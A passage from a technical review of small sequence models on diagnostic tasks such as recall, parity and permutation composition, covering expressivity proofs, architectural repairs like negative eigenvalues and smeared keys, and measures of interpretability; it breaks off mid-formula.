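# Repairing small sequence models after diagnostic tests, and whether the repairs make them easier to understand

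## Small sequence models, diagnostic tasks and what counts as transparency

A sequence model is a neural network that reads tokens (words, characters or arbitrary symbols) in order and predicts an output at each position. The language models behind chatbots are sequence models with billions of parameters. Researchers who design new architectures also train far smaller models, often with fewer than a million parameters, on diagnostic tasks. These are artificial tasks with unambiguous answers, each built to test one capability, such as repeating a string, looking up a pair or keeping a running total. When a model fails a diagnostic task, researchers look for a repair, which is a change to the architecture or training that removes the failure.

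Repairing a model does not necessarily make it easier to understand. Transparency here means how far people can find, state and verify the mechanism behind a model's behaviour. A repaired model may solve the task in a way that nobody can follow, and a transparent model may still give wrong answers.

### How the layers remember

The sequence mixer, the layer that moves information between positions, is the part of the network that matters most here. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of small tasks for comparing such layers, sorts current mixers into families. The families differ mainly in what information they keep from earlier positions.

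Attention, the mixer of the transformer architecture, keeps information from every position so far. At position t, the layer computes a query vector qₜ and compares it with a key vector kᵢ from each position i up to t. Each comparison gives a score qₜ·kᵢ/√d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the value vectors vᵢ. If two earlier tokens carry the values 10 and 20 and get the weights 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 11. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length.

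Recurrent models keep a state of fixed size and update it at every token. The LSTM (long short-term memory, from 1997) does this with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous state. For example, if the model has to store a 7 and ignore a 3 and a 5 that follow, a gate near 1 preserves the 7 while another gate near 0 keeps the 3 and the 5 out of the state. The update is nonlinear in the previous state, so the model has to process tokens one after another, which is inefficient on graphics processors.

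Linear recurrent models drop that nonlinearity so that training can run in parallel. They include state space models (SSMs), which today usually take the form hₜ = Dₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where uₜ is the new input and the diagonal matrix Dₜ scales each coordinate of the state separately. With a scaling factor of 0.5 and the inputs 8, 0, 0, the state takes the values 8, 4, 2. Mamba, a well-known SSM, computes the factor from the input, so it can retain some tokens and let others fade.

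A different group of linear models stores pairs in a matrix. The simplest version adds each new pair, Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, and reads the matrix out with a query, Sₜqₜ. Trouble starts when a key comes back with a new value. If C first went with 3 and now goes with 5, the matrix holds both, and a query for C returns 8 (taking keys of length one). The delta rule looks up the old value before it writes:

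Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and the stored value, here 5 − 3 = 2. With βₜ = 1 the model adds the full difference, so a query for C returns 5. With βₜ = 0.5 it would add half the difference, and the query would return 4. DeltaNet is the basic form of this model, and Gated DeltaNet adds a factor that lets the whole memory decay.

### The tasks

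Six tasks recur in this literature.

| Task | What the model must do | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall | Return the value that went with a given key earlier in the input | A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1, then C | 3 |
| Copying | Repeat the source string after a separator | 8 3 6, then the separator | 8 3 6 |
| Flip-flop | Return the last written value and skip ignored ones | write 7, ignore 2, read | 7 |
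| Parity | After each bit, give 1 if the count of 1s so far is odd, otherwise 0 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 1 |
| Modular addition | Give the running sum's remainder after division by 10 | 2 7 5 | 2 9 4 |
| Permutation composition | Give the combined effect of successive rearrangements | from ABC: swap the first two, then the last two | BAC, then BCA |

The recall example comes from *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025). Keys are paired with different values in each input, so a model cannot learn the answers in advance and has to get them from the context. In multi-query recall, now the more common variant, several keys follow the same list of pairs.

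Parity, modular addition and permutation composition are state-tracking tasks, in which the model must keep a running result correct while every token changes it. Flip-flop is easier because each write erases the history, so the answer depends on a single earlier token, whereas in parity it depends on all of them. Permutations are harder in another way, because order matters. Swapping the last two letters of ABC and then the first two gives CAB, while the reverse order, used in the table, gives BCA. Zuhri and colleagues use the 60 even permutations of five positions, known as the group A₅.

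All of these tasks test behaviour. Diagnostic classifiers, despite the similar name, are small separate networks trained to read a property off the activations inside a model. They are also called probing classifiers, or probes. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe recovers the grammatical category of the current word with 85% accuracy. The probe may have identified the word and inferred the category from it, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model represents grammatical category. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), repeats a warning that this risk grows with the complexity of the probe. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a partial safeguard called selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Selectivity guards against probes that infer the property themselves, but even when the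 model does represent the property, it may never use it, and selectivity cannot establish that it does.

### The present pattern of failures

Tasklets, which appeared in November 2026, gives the broadest recent picture of which layers fail on which tasks. Zuhri and colleagues trained 24 architectures on 16 tasks at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Each of the 1,152 runs took about seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The paper describes the models as having roughly 150,000 to 200,000 parameters, though its full list ranges from 143,728 to 213,728. Each task had 100,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples.

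Attention does best on recall, and some delta-rule models follow closely. Most diagonal linear models do poorly, as do the two nonlinear recurrent models, the LSTM and GRU. The order is much the same for copying. On the state-tracking tasks, modular addition and permutation composition, the LSTM and GRU do substantially better than attention and both families of linear recurrent models, which score near zero. Counting how often a token occurred is hard for virtually every architecture, and sorting tokens by frequency is harder still. Nearly all the architectures can memorise a fixed table.

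For most tasks, a test sample counts as correct only if the model gets every scored position right. On a task with 128 outputs, a model that is right at 99% of positions, with independent errors, gets only about 28% of samples right. To pass the 90% mark at which Zuhri and colleagues call a task solved, it would have to be right at about 99.9% of positions. A score near zero on modular addition could therefore mean either that the model fails completely or that it tracks the sum correctly at first and then makes errors. Flip-flop, stack operations and memorisation use the average over single tokens instead, which has the opposite bias because a model that misreads the stored value once in a thousand reads still scores 99.9%.

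For each pairing of architecture and task, Zuhri and colleagues report only the run with the lowest validation loss among the three learning rates. They do not justify this choice, but *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) provides a good reason for it. In more than 3,000 runs on recall and copying, attention worked across a wide range of learning rates, whereas recurrent models such as Mamba succeeded only in a narrow range and scored near zero outside it. A benchmark that used one shared learning rate, or averaged over several, would therefore largely measure which models happened to suit the rates chosen. The best run comes closer to measuring what the layer can learn.

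The three learning rates in Tasklets lie a factor of ten apart, and Okpekpe and Orvieto showed that a coarse grid can miss the range that works. Tasklets also uses only one random seed. In one recall experiment by Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a preprint of preliminary results, the same model with the same training solved the task on one seed out of ten, so a single-seed benchmark would most likely have recorded a failure. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) reports the maximum over five seeds, which also measures what is possible rather than how often it happens. A high score in Tasklets is therefore solid evidence that a layer can do the task at that size, while a low score is weaker evidence that it can't.

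Some of the gaps also reflect configuration choices. Zuhri and colleagues kept the recurrent states smaller than the length of the inputs, which makes recall harder. Boesch and Wee found that with a large state, every recurrent layer they tried solved every setting of their basic recall task. Zuhri and colleagues suggest that delta-rule models beat diagonal ones on recall because they manage stored pairs directly. But all six delta-rule models in the benchmark also include a short convolution, a layer that blends each token with the few before it, and the settings list one for only three of the ten diagonal models. For state tracking, Zuhri and colleagues ran Gated DeltaProduct, a delta-rule model with several updates per token, without negative eigenvalues, the option that lets an update flip the sign of stored content. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), removing that option from a linear recurrent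 model had little effect on recall but substantially harmed state tracking.

### From a failure to a change

A diagnostic benchmark detects a failure. To repair it, researchers must form a hypothesis about the cause, change one part of the model, and retest with everything else kept the same. They can then inspect the model's internals to see whether the change worked for the reason they expected.

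Boesch and Wee's preprint illustrates the middle steps. Recurrent models with a fixed state were known to trail attention on recall. One candidate cause was the diagonal update, which can fade the memory but cannot replace a single stored pair. To test this, they took a model whose update has a diagonal part and a delta-rule-like part, and switched off the second without changing the state size or the number of parameters. Over ten seeds, with 32 pairs to remember, the full version's accuracy was 0.32 higher. As a control, they shuffled the pairings and checked whether the trained model still produced the old values, since a model that looks things up has to follow the new pairing. The hypothesis looked right until they gave both versions a short convolution, which shrank the lead to 0.03. Tuning the learning rate as well left almost no lead. The delta-rule part therefore helps mostly in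 models that lack something else, which a comparison of two whole architectures would have missed.

Many studies stop after retesting the model. Arora and colleagues criticize earlier work on recall for judging architectures by accuracy alone, even though the task is simple enough to investigate which mechanism solves it. They use interchange interventions, in which they replace an internal activation with the one the same component produced on another input, run the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes.

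In their set-up, the two inputs differ in one token. The clean input is the recall example from the table. The corrupted input replaces the first C with another symbol, so it no longer shows that C went with 3, and the probability of the right answer drops sharply. The experimenters then copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, one position at a time. If restoring the activations at the 3 recovers the answer, the model had already stored there which key came before it. This indicates induction, a two-step mechanism that first records which token preceded which and later uses that record to retrieve the answer. If the answer is recovered only by restoring the activations at the final C, an earlier layer had already done the whole lookup at that position, and such a model could have the same accuracy as one that uses induction.

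Studying the internal mechanisms of models has so far helped explain repairs more than it has suggested them. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) cites Orgad and colleagues as judging that few findings about these mechanisms have led to concrete improvements in performance.

### Measures of transparency

Whether a repaired model has become more transparent depends on the measure, and at least four are in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, defines versions of most of them.

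The most direct way to measure transparency is to test whether an explanation of some part of the model helps people predict what the model will do on new inputs. The measure is the accuracy of people who saw the explanation minus the accuracy of people who didn't. If 75% of predictions are right with the explanation and 60% without it, the explanation improves accuracy by 15 percentage points. Researchers can also compare the share of errors that people fix with and without the explanation, or measure whether two people interpret it the same way. Such studies are expensive, and an explanation that is clear to a specialist may be unclear to everyone else. The studies also don't test whether the explanation is true, and a false one can still lead to good predictions on ordinary inputs while failing on unusual ones.

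Circuit size is easier to measure. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour, and other things being equal, a circuit of ten parts is easier to study than one of a thousand. But size doesn't measure how easy the parts are to interpret. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that neurons with several meanings can arise without it. A small circuit of such neurons may be harder to describe than a larger one whose neurons each respond to one thing. Weight-sparse models, whose training forces most weights to zero, are an attempt to get circuits that are both small and readable. A circuit's measured size also applies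 only to the inputs on which it was tested.

Interventions test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Barez and colleagues list several such tests besides the interchange just described. Disabling the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and should damage it far more than disabling random parts of the same size. The behaviour should survive when reference activations replace everything outside the circuit. Other behaviours should not change. Interventions provide the strongest evidence of the four that a mechanism is real, but *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that matching the model's outputs is necessary but not sufficient for a circuit to match its algorithm. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used four automatic methods to produce 1,680 candidate circuits across fourteen tasks, and found that ranking them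 by faithfulness sometimes put a worse circuit above a better one. How often this happened depended on the kind of intervention. Interventions can also push a network into states that no real input would produce, a limit that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists along with the incompleteness of circuits and the bias of human labels.

The last measure is how exactly one can divide an output among the parts that produced it. In a transformer, every layer adds its result to a running total, so the final activation is the sum of the input embedding and the contributions of all the layers. If the total in favour of some answer is 5, one might find that 3 came from an attention layer and 2 from the layer after it. Layer normalisation rescales the running total by a factor that depends on the input, so the division works by holding that factor fixed for the input at hand. Even where the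 sum is exact, it does not show what a contribution represents or what removing it would do. The second layer's input includes the first layer's output, so without the first layer's 3, the second might have added something other than 2.

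## Proofs of what an architecture cannot compute, and the changes they suggest

A low score on a diagnostic task is only weak evidence that an architecture can't do the task, because training may have missed weights that would work. A proof can rule out every setting of the weights. It can also identify the operation that the architecture lacks, so researchers know what to add. In state tracking, for example, the missing operation was a change of sign.

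### Parity by hand

The simplest linear recurrence keeps a single number and multiplies it by a factor at each token:

hₜ = a(xₜ)hₜ₋₁, with h₀ = 1

To solve parity, a model must switch its state between two values at every 1 and leave it unchanged at every 0. With a(1) = −1 and a(0) = 1, the input 1 0 1 1 takes the state through −1, −1, 1, −1. A negative state means that the count of 1s so far is odd, so the model correctly outputs 1 1 0 1. If the factor a has to lie between 0 and 1, as in Mamba, the state starts positive and can never become negative, nor can it grow back after it shrinks.

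Real layers also add a term for the new input, hₜ = a(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ), but this does not solve the parity problem. Suppose that every token is a 1, that a = 0.5 and b = 1, and that the state starts at 0. The state goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 and approaches 2, while the correct parity keeps alternating. From the ninth token on, the state is 2.00 to two decimals, and nothing that reads it at that precision can recover the parity. Setting a = 1 instead makes the state a running count. Parity is the count's remainder after division by 2, but the count grows with the input and eventually exceeds any fixed number of digits.

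In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this. Their theorem concerns the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, the matrix that multiplies the old state. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix scales particular directions, and in a diagonal model they are the entries on the diagonal. A linear recurrent model with finite precision and finitely many layers can solve parity at every input length only if some layer has an eigenvalue that is negative or not a real number. Sarrof and colleagues had already proved this for diagonal models, and the extension matters because DeltaNet isn't diagonal. Adding more layers without such an eigenvalue doesn't help, because once the first layer has settled on a long run of 1s, the next layer receives a constant input and settles too.

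The proof suggests replacing Mamba's original factor s, which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. This small change requires no extra computation. Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256, using a scale on which random guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. On parity, the best score from three runs rose from 0.000 to 1.000 for Mamba, and from 0.017 to 1.000 for DeltaNet with the matching change.

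The theorem doesn't strictly explain the failures at these lengths. A count up to 256 fits in nine bits, so a model could solve short sequences by counting. Grazzi and colleagues point out that this solution is hard to learn, because the output has to switch between 0 and 1 each time the count goes up by one. The proof led to a repair that works, but the repair partly fixed a training problem.

### From sign flips to swaps and rotations

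For DeltaNet, rearranging the delta rule from the previous section brings out the transition matrix:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. The key k has length one, so kᵀk = 1, and applying the transition matrix to the key gives

(I − βkkᵀ)k = k − βk(kᵀk) = (1 − β)k

The eigenvalue along k is therefore 1 − β. The matrix leaves any direction perpendicular to k unchanged, so all the other eigenvalues are 1. Standard DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative, and by the theorem it cannot compute parity. Grazzi and colleagues extended the range of β to between 0 and 2. At β = 2, the eigenvalue along k is −1 and the matrix is a reflection. If the value stored under key C is 3 and the new value is 0, the update gives 3 + 2(0 − 3) = −3, which reverses the sign of the stored value.

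The same reflection can swap two items. With k = (1/√2, −1/√2), the matrix kkᵀ has 1/2 on its diagonal and −1/2 elsewhere, so I − 2kkᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and turns the state (3, 5) into (5, 3). The change motivated by the parity proof therefore also lets DeltaNet track swaps.

A full test of this uses S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five items. When Grazzi and colleagues allowed only swaps and the identity as inputs, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully. With the original range, even a five-layer model generalised only slightly beyond the training length of 32. But when they allowed all 120 permutations as inputs, every model they tried stopped getting whole sequences right before length 30.

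One reflection per token is not enough for permutations that move three or more items. For example, swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, which shifts every letter by one place, and three such shifts restore ABC. Each swap is a reflection, and two reflections make a rotation by twice the angle between their mirrors. The mirrors for these two swaps are 60° apart, so together they rotate by 120°. Repeating this rotation counts modulo 3, because three rotations complete the circle.

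A second theorem by Grazzi and colleagues shows that a model with finite precision and a fixed number of layers needs rotation to count modulo m, unless m is a power of two. Specifically, some product of its transition matrices must have an eigenvalue that isn't a real number. Powers of two are exempt because several layers can each track one parity, like the digits of a binary counter. Mamba's transition matrices are diagonal with real entries, so their products have only real eigenvalues. The wider range should therefore help Mamba with parity and help it less with modular arithmetic, and it did. On modular arithmetic without brackets, Mamba rose from 0.095 to 0.241 and DeltaNet from 0.314 to 0.971.

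DeltaNet can produce rotations by stacking layers. The first layer marks each position as odd or even, and the second applies one reflection at odd positions and a different one at even positions, so every two tokens combine into a rotation. Grazzi and colleagues proved that two layers of reflections are enough for addition modulo any m. They also encoded each S₅ permutation as four tokens, which gives the model four reflections to carry it out. With this encoding, a five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range worked well up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations.

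### Several reflections per token

Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, built the extra reflections into the layer. DeltaProduct applies the delta rule n times to each token, each time with a different key, value and β. For n = 2 the transition matrix is

(I − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ)(I − β₂k₂k₂ᵀ)

A permutation that moves at most n + 1 items takes at most n swaps, so one DeltaProduct layer can represent it. The keys have to differ, because repeating a reflection undoes it. Multiplying the updates also works better than adding them in a single step. No factor in the product can lengthen a vector, so the state can't grow uncontrollably over long inputs. Adding the updates doesn't guarantee this, and it produces a symmetric matrix, which can't represent a rotation because its eigenvalues are always real. The drawback of DeltaProduct is that its running time grows in proportion to n.

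Grazzi and colleagues also proved that, with enough reflections and layers, such models can do any task that a finite-state machine can do. In the worst case, the number of layers their construction needs grows exponentially with the number of states, and the bound for a ten-state machine is 1,024 layers. They conjecture that a better construction would need far fewer.

### Limits that more layers do not lift

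Before the work on negative eigenvalues, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, studied state tracking using circuit complexity, the study of how large and deep a circuit must be to solve a problem. They proved that Mamba and the earlier SSM S4, with a fixed number of layers, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Informally, these are the problems that a highly parallel computation can finish in a fixed number of steps, however long the input is. Transformers have the same limit. Composing permutations of five items is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, and most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, none of these models can compose sequences of such permutations of every length. The same holds for tasks that contain this problem, such as following a chess game from the start and end square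 of each move.

The proof allows the number of digits to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba*, reached the same limit even when the number of digits grows as a polynomial of the length. Merrill and colleagues proposed letting the input determine a full transition matrix, which is a different repair from a sign change. In their experiments, one layer of this model learned to compose permutations, as did one layer of an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network.

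Parity lies inside TC⁰, so this argument cannot explain why Mamba fails on it. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more precise limit for diagonal models. It allows the factors to be complex numbers, so each coordinate of the state can rotate as well as shrink. With finite precision, one layer can track a group if and only if the order of operations never matters, as in addition.

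Part of the reason is that diagonal matrices scale each coordinate separately, so multiplying them gives the same result in either order. The added term b(xₜ) does make the state depend on order, and dealing with it is the hard part of the proof. Shakerinava and colleagues showed that coordinates which shrink, grow or drift don't help track a group, and that freezing them loses nothing. The remaining coordinates rotate about some centre. If two tokens rotated the same coordinate about different centres, some sequence of tokens would combine the rotations into a plain shift, and repeating that sequence would push the state beyond any finite precision. All the rotations of a coordinate must therefore share a centre, so their order doesn't matter.

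Adding diagonal layers lets a model track more groups, but not all of them. A model with k diagonal layers can track a group if and only if the group can be split into k stages, with order not mattering within any stage. S₃, the six permutations of three items, splits into parity and counting modulo 3, so two layers are enough. A group that can be split this way for some k is called solvable. The smallest group that is not solvable is A₅, so no number of diagonal layers can track it. This is why Merrill and colleagues and Zuhri and colleagues chose A₅ as their hard case.

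The results rest on different assumptions:

| Result | Models | Layers | Precision | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues: no composition of five-item permutations | SSMs whose transition matrix is diagonal or ignores the input | Fixed number | Grows with the logarithm of the length | NC¹ is larger than TC⁰ |
| Grazzi and colleagues: parity needs a negative or non-real eigenvalue | All linear recurrent models | Any finite number | Finite | None |
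| Grazzi and colleagues: counting modulo m needs a non-real eigenvalue in some product, unless m is a power of two | All linear recurrent models | Any finite number | Finite | None |
| Shakerinava and colleagues: k layers track exactly the groups that split into k stages | Complex diagonal SSMs | k | Finite | None |

### What the wider range changed in trained models

*On Subquadratic Architectures*, the comparison from June 2026, directly tests the repair on Gated DeltaNet. The models had two layers and trained on sequences of up to 128 tokens. The test scored only the answer in the final position. Three of the tasks involve counting. In aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the model has to handle blocks of equal length, such as aaabbb, and in majority it has to name the most common symbol. Each cell gives the score with the standard range, then with the wider one.

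| Task | Length 128 | Length 512 | Length 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.060 → 1.000 | 0.014 → 1.000 | 0.003 → 0.472 |
| S₃ permutations | 0.141 → 1.000 | 0.036 → 1.000 | 0.004 → 0.667 |
| Addition modulo 5 | 0.361 → 0.495 | 0.340 → 0.468 | 0.328 → 0.452 |
| aⁿbⁿ | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.993 → 0.993 | 0.820 → 0.983 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.981 → 1.000 | 0.805 → 0.582 | 0.322 → 0.233 |
| Majority | 0.991 → 1.000 | 0.717 → 0.776 | 0.268 → 0.317 |

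The scale of these scores is unclear. The paper describes them as accuracy at the target position, but that description must be incomplete, because parity has only two possible answers and guessing should score about 0.5, yet the standard model scored 0.060. A score of 1.000 can safely be read as a solved task, but the 0.472 for parity at length 2,048 could mean anything from guessing to a partly working solution.

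The repair clearly worked for parity and S₃ up to four times the training length. The cause of the breakdown at 2,048 tokens has not been established. One possibility is that the state shrinks too much, because the learned factors are only close to −1 and Gated DeltaNet also lets its whole memory decay. If the state kept 99% of its size at each token, 28% would remain after 128 tokens but only about a billionth after 2,048, and rounding errors could then hide the sign.

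Addition modulo 5 is harder to explain. The theorem about two layers of reflections covers it, but assumes that each layer can process its state in complicated ways before passing it on, usually with a small feed-forward network. The models here had two layers but no such networks. We can't tell from the scores whether the right weights don't exist in this stripped-down model or training didn't find them.

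The repair can make a model worse at counting. At length 512, the score on aⁿbⁿcⁿ fell from 0.805 to 0.582. The delta rule replaces old values, whereas counting requires adding to them, so the paper's analysis predicts that both versions of Gated DeltaNet will have trouble counting. It doesn't predict that the wider range would make counting worse, and on aⁿbⁿ at length 2,048 the wider range helped. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the scores are only from the best of five seeds. A mixed xLSTM model, which alternates linear layers with nonlinear recurrent ones, scored 1.000 on all three state-tracking tasks at every length, but its nonlinear layers have to process tokens one after another.

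The same comparison gives mixed evidence that the repair helps outside diagnostic tasks. Language models with 400 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of code, solved 14.94% of programming problems within 64 attempts with the standard range and 13.07% with the wider one. These models also had three attention layers. In time-series forecasting models, the wider range reduced the error at all five sizes, from 0.882 to 0.792 for the smallest and from 0.735 to 0.714 for the largest.

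### Why the scores in Tasklets stayed near zero

Every delta-rule model in Tasklets failed at state tracking even though a repair had existed for two years, mainly because Zuhri and colleagues apparently didn't use it. Their Gated DeltaProduct made two updates per token but ran without negative eigenvalues. They give no range for β in DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, but they describe it as a weight that interpolates between the old value and the new one, which implies a range of 0 to 1. The standard models in the June comparison failed in the same way.

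Grazzi and colleagues proved that a product of two updates has no negative or complex eigenvalues if each update's own eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. A model with two such updates per token therefore can't solve parity at every length. It can't solve addition modulo 10 either, because when all the inputs are 0s and 1s, the running remainder is odd exactly when the count of 1s is odd, so a model that solved addition modulo 10 could also solve parity.

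The wider range would probably not have been enough for permutation composition, because permutations in A₅ can take more swaps than those in S₃. Every permutation in S₃ takes at most two swaps. Of the 60 in A₅, 24 cycle all five positions, and each of those takes four. A single reflection per token falls well short of that, and the five-layer DeltaNet that Grazzi and colleagues tested on S₅ failed even with the wider range. One model in the benchmark, PaTH, did have the wider range, and it also scored near zero. PaTH is a variant of attention that encodes positions with matrices of the form I − βwwᵀ, with β up to 2. The strict scoring of whole samples also made success less likely.

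### What training finds

An impossibility proof holds for all weights, but a proof that an architecture can do a task shows only that suitable weights exist, and training often fails to find them. Siems and colleagues proved that two layers of DeltaNet with the wider range can track the symmetries of any regular polygon, including S₃, the symmetries of the triangle. When they trained such models, they needed three layers. In the June comparison, a two-layer Gated DeltaNet later reached a perfect score on S₃, so some training set-up can find suitable weights, though the one Siems and colleagues used did not. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that diagonal models can track certain groups, but found that the models often failed to learn them in training.

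Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) show in *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks* that the right eigenvalues are not enough. They compared two new layers, both of which can have negative and complex eigenvalues. One computes each coordinate of the state from several of its own past values. The other divides the state into small blocks and mixes all the coordinates within each block. The block layer solved the tasks for the groups S₃, S₄ and S₅, the last with blocks of size five and as few as 200,000 parameters. The layer that used past values got worse as the groups grew, and giving it more past values didn't help. They conclude that how a layer mixes its state matters more than its eigenvalues, although their experiment can't prove that the weaker layer is incapable of the task.

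DeltaProduct with four updates per token, which in theory is exactly enough for S₅, failed in their experiments with limited data but succeeded when they used about as much as Siems and colleagues had. They also greatly improved both new layers by rescaling the weights on the old state and the new input so that their absolute values sum to one. They say this makes the solutions easier to learn without enlarging what the layers can represent.

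The constructions in these theorems give researchers a specific mechanism to look for, although none of the theorems is about transparency. In a model that solves parity by sign flips, some factor should be close to −1 at every 1 and close to 1 at every 0, which researchers can check by printing the factors. But a trained model may have learned another solution, or spread this one over many coordinates and layers. Dubinin and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of their trained block models on S₅ and found negative ones from block size two and complex ones from block size three. A model needs these to compose permutations by reflection and rotation, but the layer that failed had such eigenvalues too. A stronger test would be to set β to 0 at a single swap in a DeltaNet that has learned to track swaps. If the model works as the proof suggests, all its later answers should be the same as if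 that swap had not happened.

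## Controlled experiments on recall from context

Models fail at recall and parity for different reasons. If a linear recurrent model's state can't change sign, no choice of weights solves parity at every length. But many models that fail at recall have far more memory than the task needs, so researchers have looked for the cause by changing one component, retraining the model and comparing the results. Since 2022, several of their repairs have relied on the same small operation, which gives each token some information about the previous token.

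### Smeared keys

Suppose a transformer with one attention layer reads A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 and then a second C, and should answer 3. The query from the second C matches the key of the first C, but the value at that position can't contain the 3 because a token can't access later tokens. The next position holds the right value, but its key describes only a 3, so C's query doesn't match it. A transformer with two attention layers can solve this by induction, because its first layer can copy C into the position of the 3.

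Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, built the missing link into the layer by blending each key with the key of the token before it:

k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Each attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer) learns its own σ(α), a number between 0 and 1. Suppose σ(α) is 0.1, different tokens have perpendicular keys of length one, and C's query scores 10 against C's unblended key. The key at the 3 is now nine-tenths C, so it scores 9. The two Cs score 1 each, and all other positions score 0. After the softmax, the 3 has about 99.9% of the weight. The layer doesn't blend the values, so the output is almost exactly 3. If σ(α) were 0.5, the 3 and the two Cs would tie, so the head has to learn to give the previous token's key more weight than the current token's.

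The experiment used language models trained on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss at the 500th token from its loss at the 50th. In standard transformers with at least two layers, this benefit jumps early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), at the same time as induction heads appear. One-layer models never benefit much from earlier text. If induction causes the jump, smeared keys should produce it in one-layer models and perhaps make it happen earlier in deeper ones, and they did both.

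A hypothesis about the mechanism suggested this change, which is rare. The result is also better evidence than the coincidence in timing, because the experimenters changed the architecture and the improvement shifted in response. Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence as weak for large models, because other mechanisms may contribute there.

Okpekpe and Orvieto later found a similar effect with a short convolution. On multi-query recall, a one-layer transformer scored 2% without a convolution, 99% with one on the keys, and 2% with one on the queries. The example explains both results, since adding earlier tokens to the 3's key marks it as C's partner, while adding them to the final C's query does not. A convolution on the values alone also gave 99%, which is harder to explain, because mixing C into the 3's value doesn't help the final C's query match the 3's key. A convolution that also included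 the next token would help, because the first C's value would then include the 3.

### Recall as a design target

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) brought the same idea to state space models. Its H3 layer combines two SSMs. The state of the first holds recent tokens, which gives the layer access to the previous token. The second has a diagonal update and serves as long-term memory. When the layer reads the 3 in the example, it multiplies the 3's value by the C from the previous token and adds the product to the memory. When C appears again, the layer multiplies the memory by C's query to retrieve the 3.

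Hazy Research (2023), the Stanford lab that developed H3, reported that H3 scored 99.1 on associative recall with a single query, compared with 20.1 and 27.1 for two earlier SSMs and 100 for attention. A 125-million-parameter H3 language model came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

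The near-perfect recall score was a poor predictor of recall in real text. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters to compare attention with gated convolutions, a group in which they included H3 and two similar models, Hyena and RWKV. The best gated convolutions trailed attention by up to 2.1 perplexity points. The paper attributes 82% of this gap to tokens that a model could predict by recalling earlier text, such as the end of a repeated phrase. An earlier version, *Measuring and Improving Recall in Convolutional Language Models*, covered 14 models and reported 76%, so the share depends on which models are compared.

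This breakdown shows where the gap occurs but doesn't prove what causes it. The hybrid models in *Zoology* provide stronger evidence, because adding attention only at positions selected based on the input closed 97.4% of the gap.

The old test was too easy because it had only one query per input and a vocabulary of about 50 tokens. Multi-query recall has several queries per input and a vocabulary of about 8,000, so the model has to keep many pairs retrievable at once and tell far more symbols apart. In one of Okpekpe and Orvieto's set-ups, H3 recalled only about 24% of the values on the new task. Hazy Research reports in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) that it spent weeks revising the task to find a suitable version.

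*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) then introduced Based, which divides the work between two kinds of layer. Short convolutions combine each token with its neighbours, so the position of the 3 also carries information about C. Linear attention can then store the 3 under C's key in a matrix memory and retrieve it at any distance. This is the additive memory described earlier, except that the layer first applies a function φ to the keys and queries. Based chooses φ so that

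φ(q)·φ(k) = 1 + q·k + (q·k)²/2

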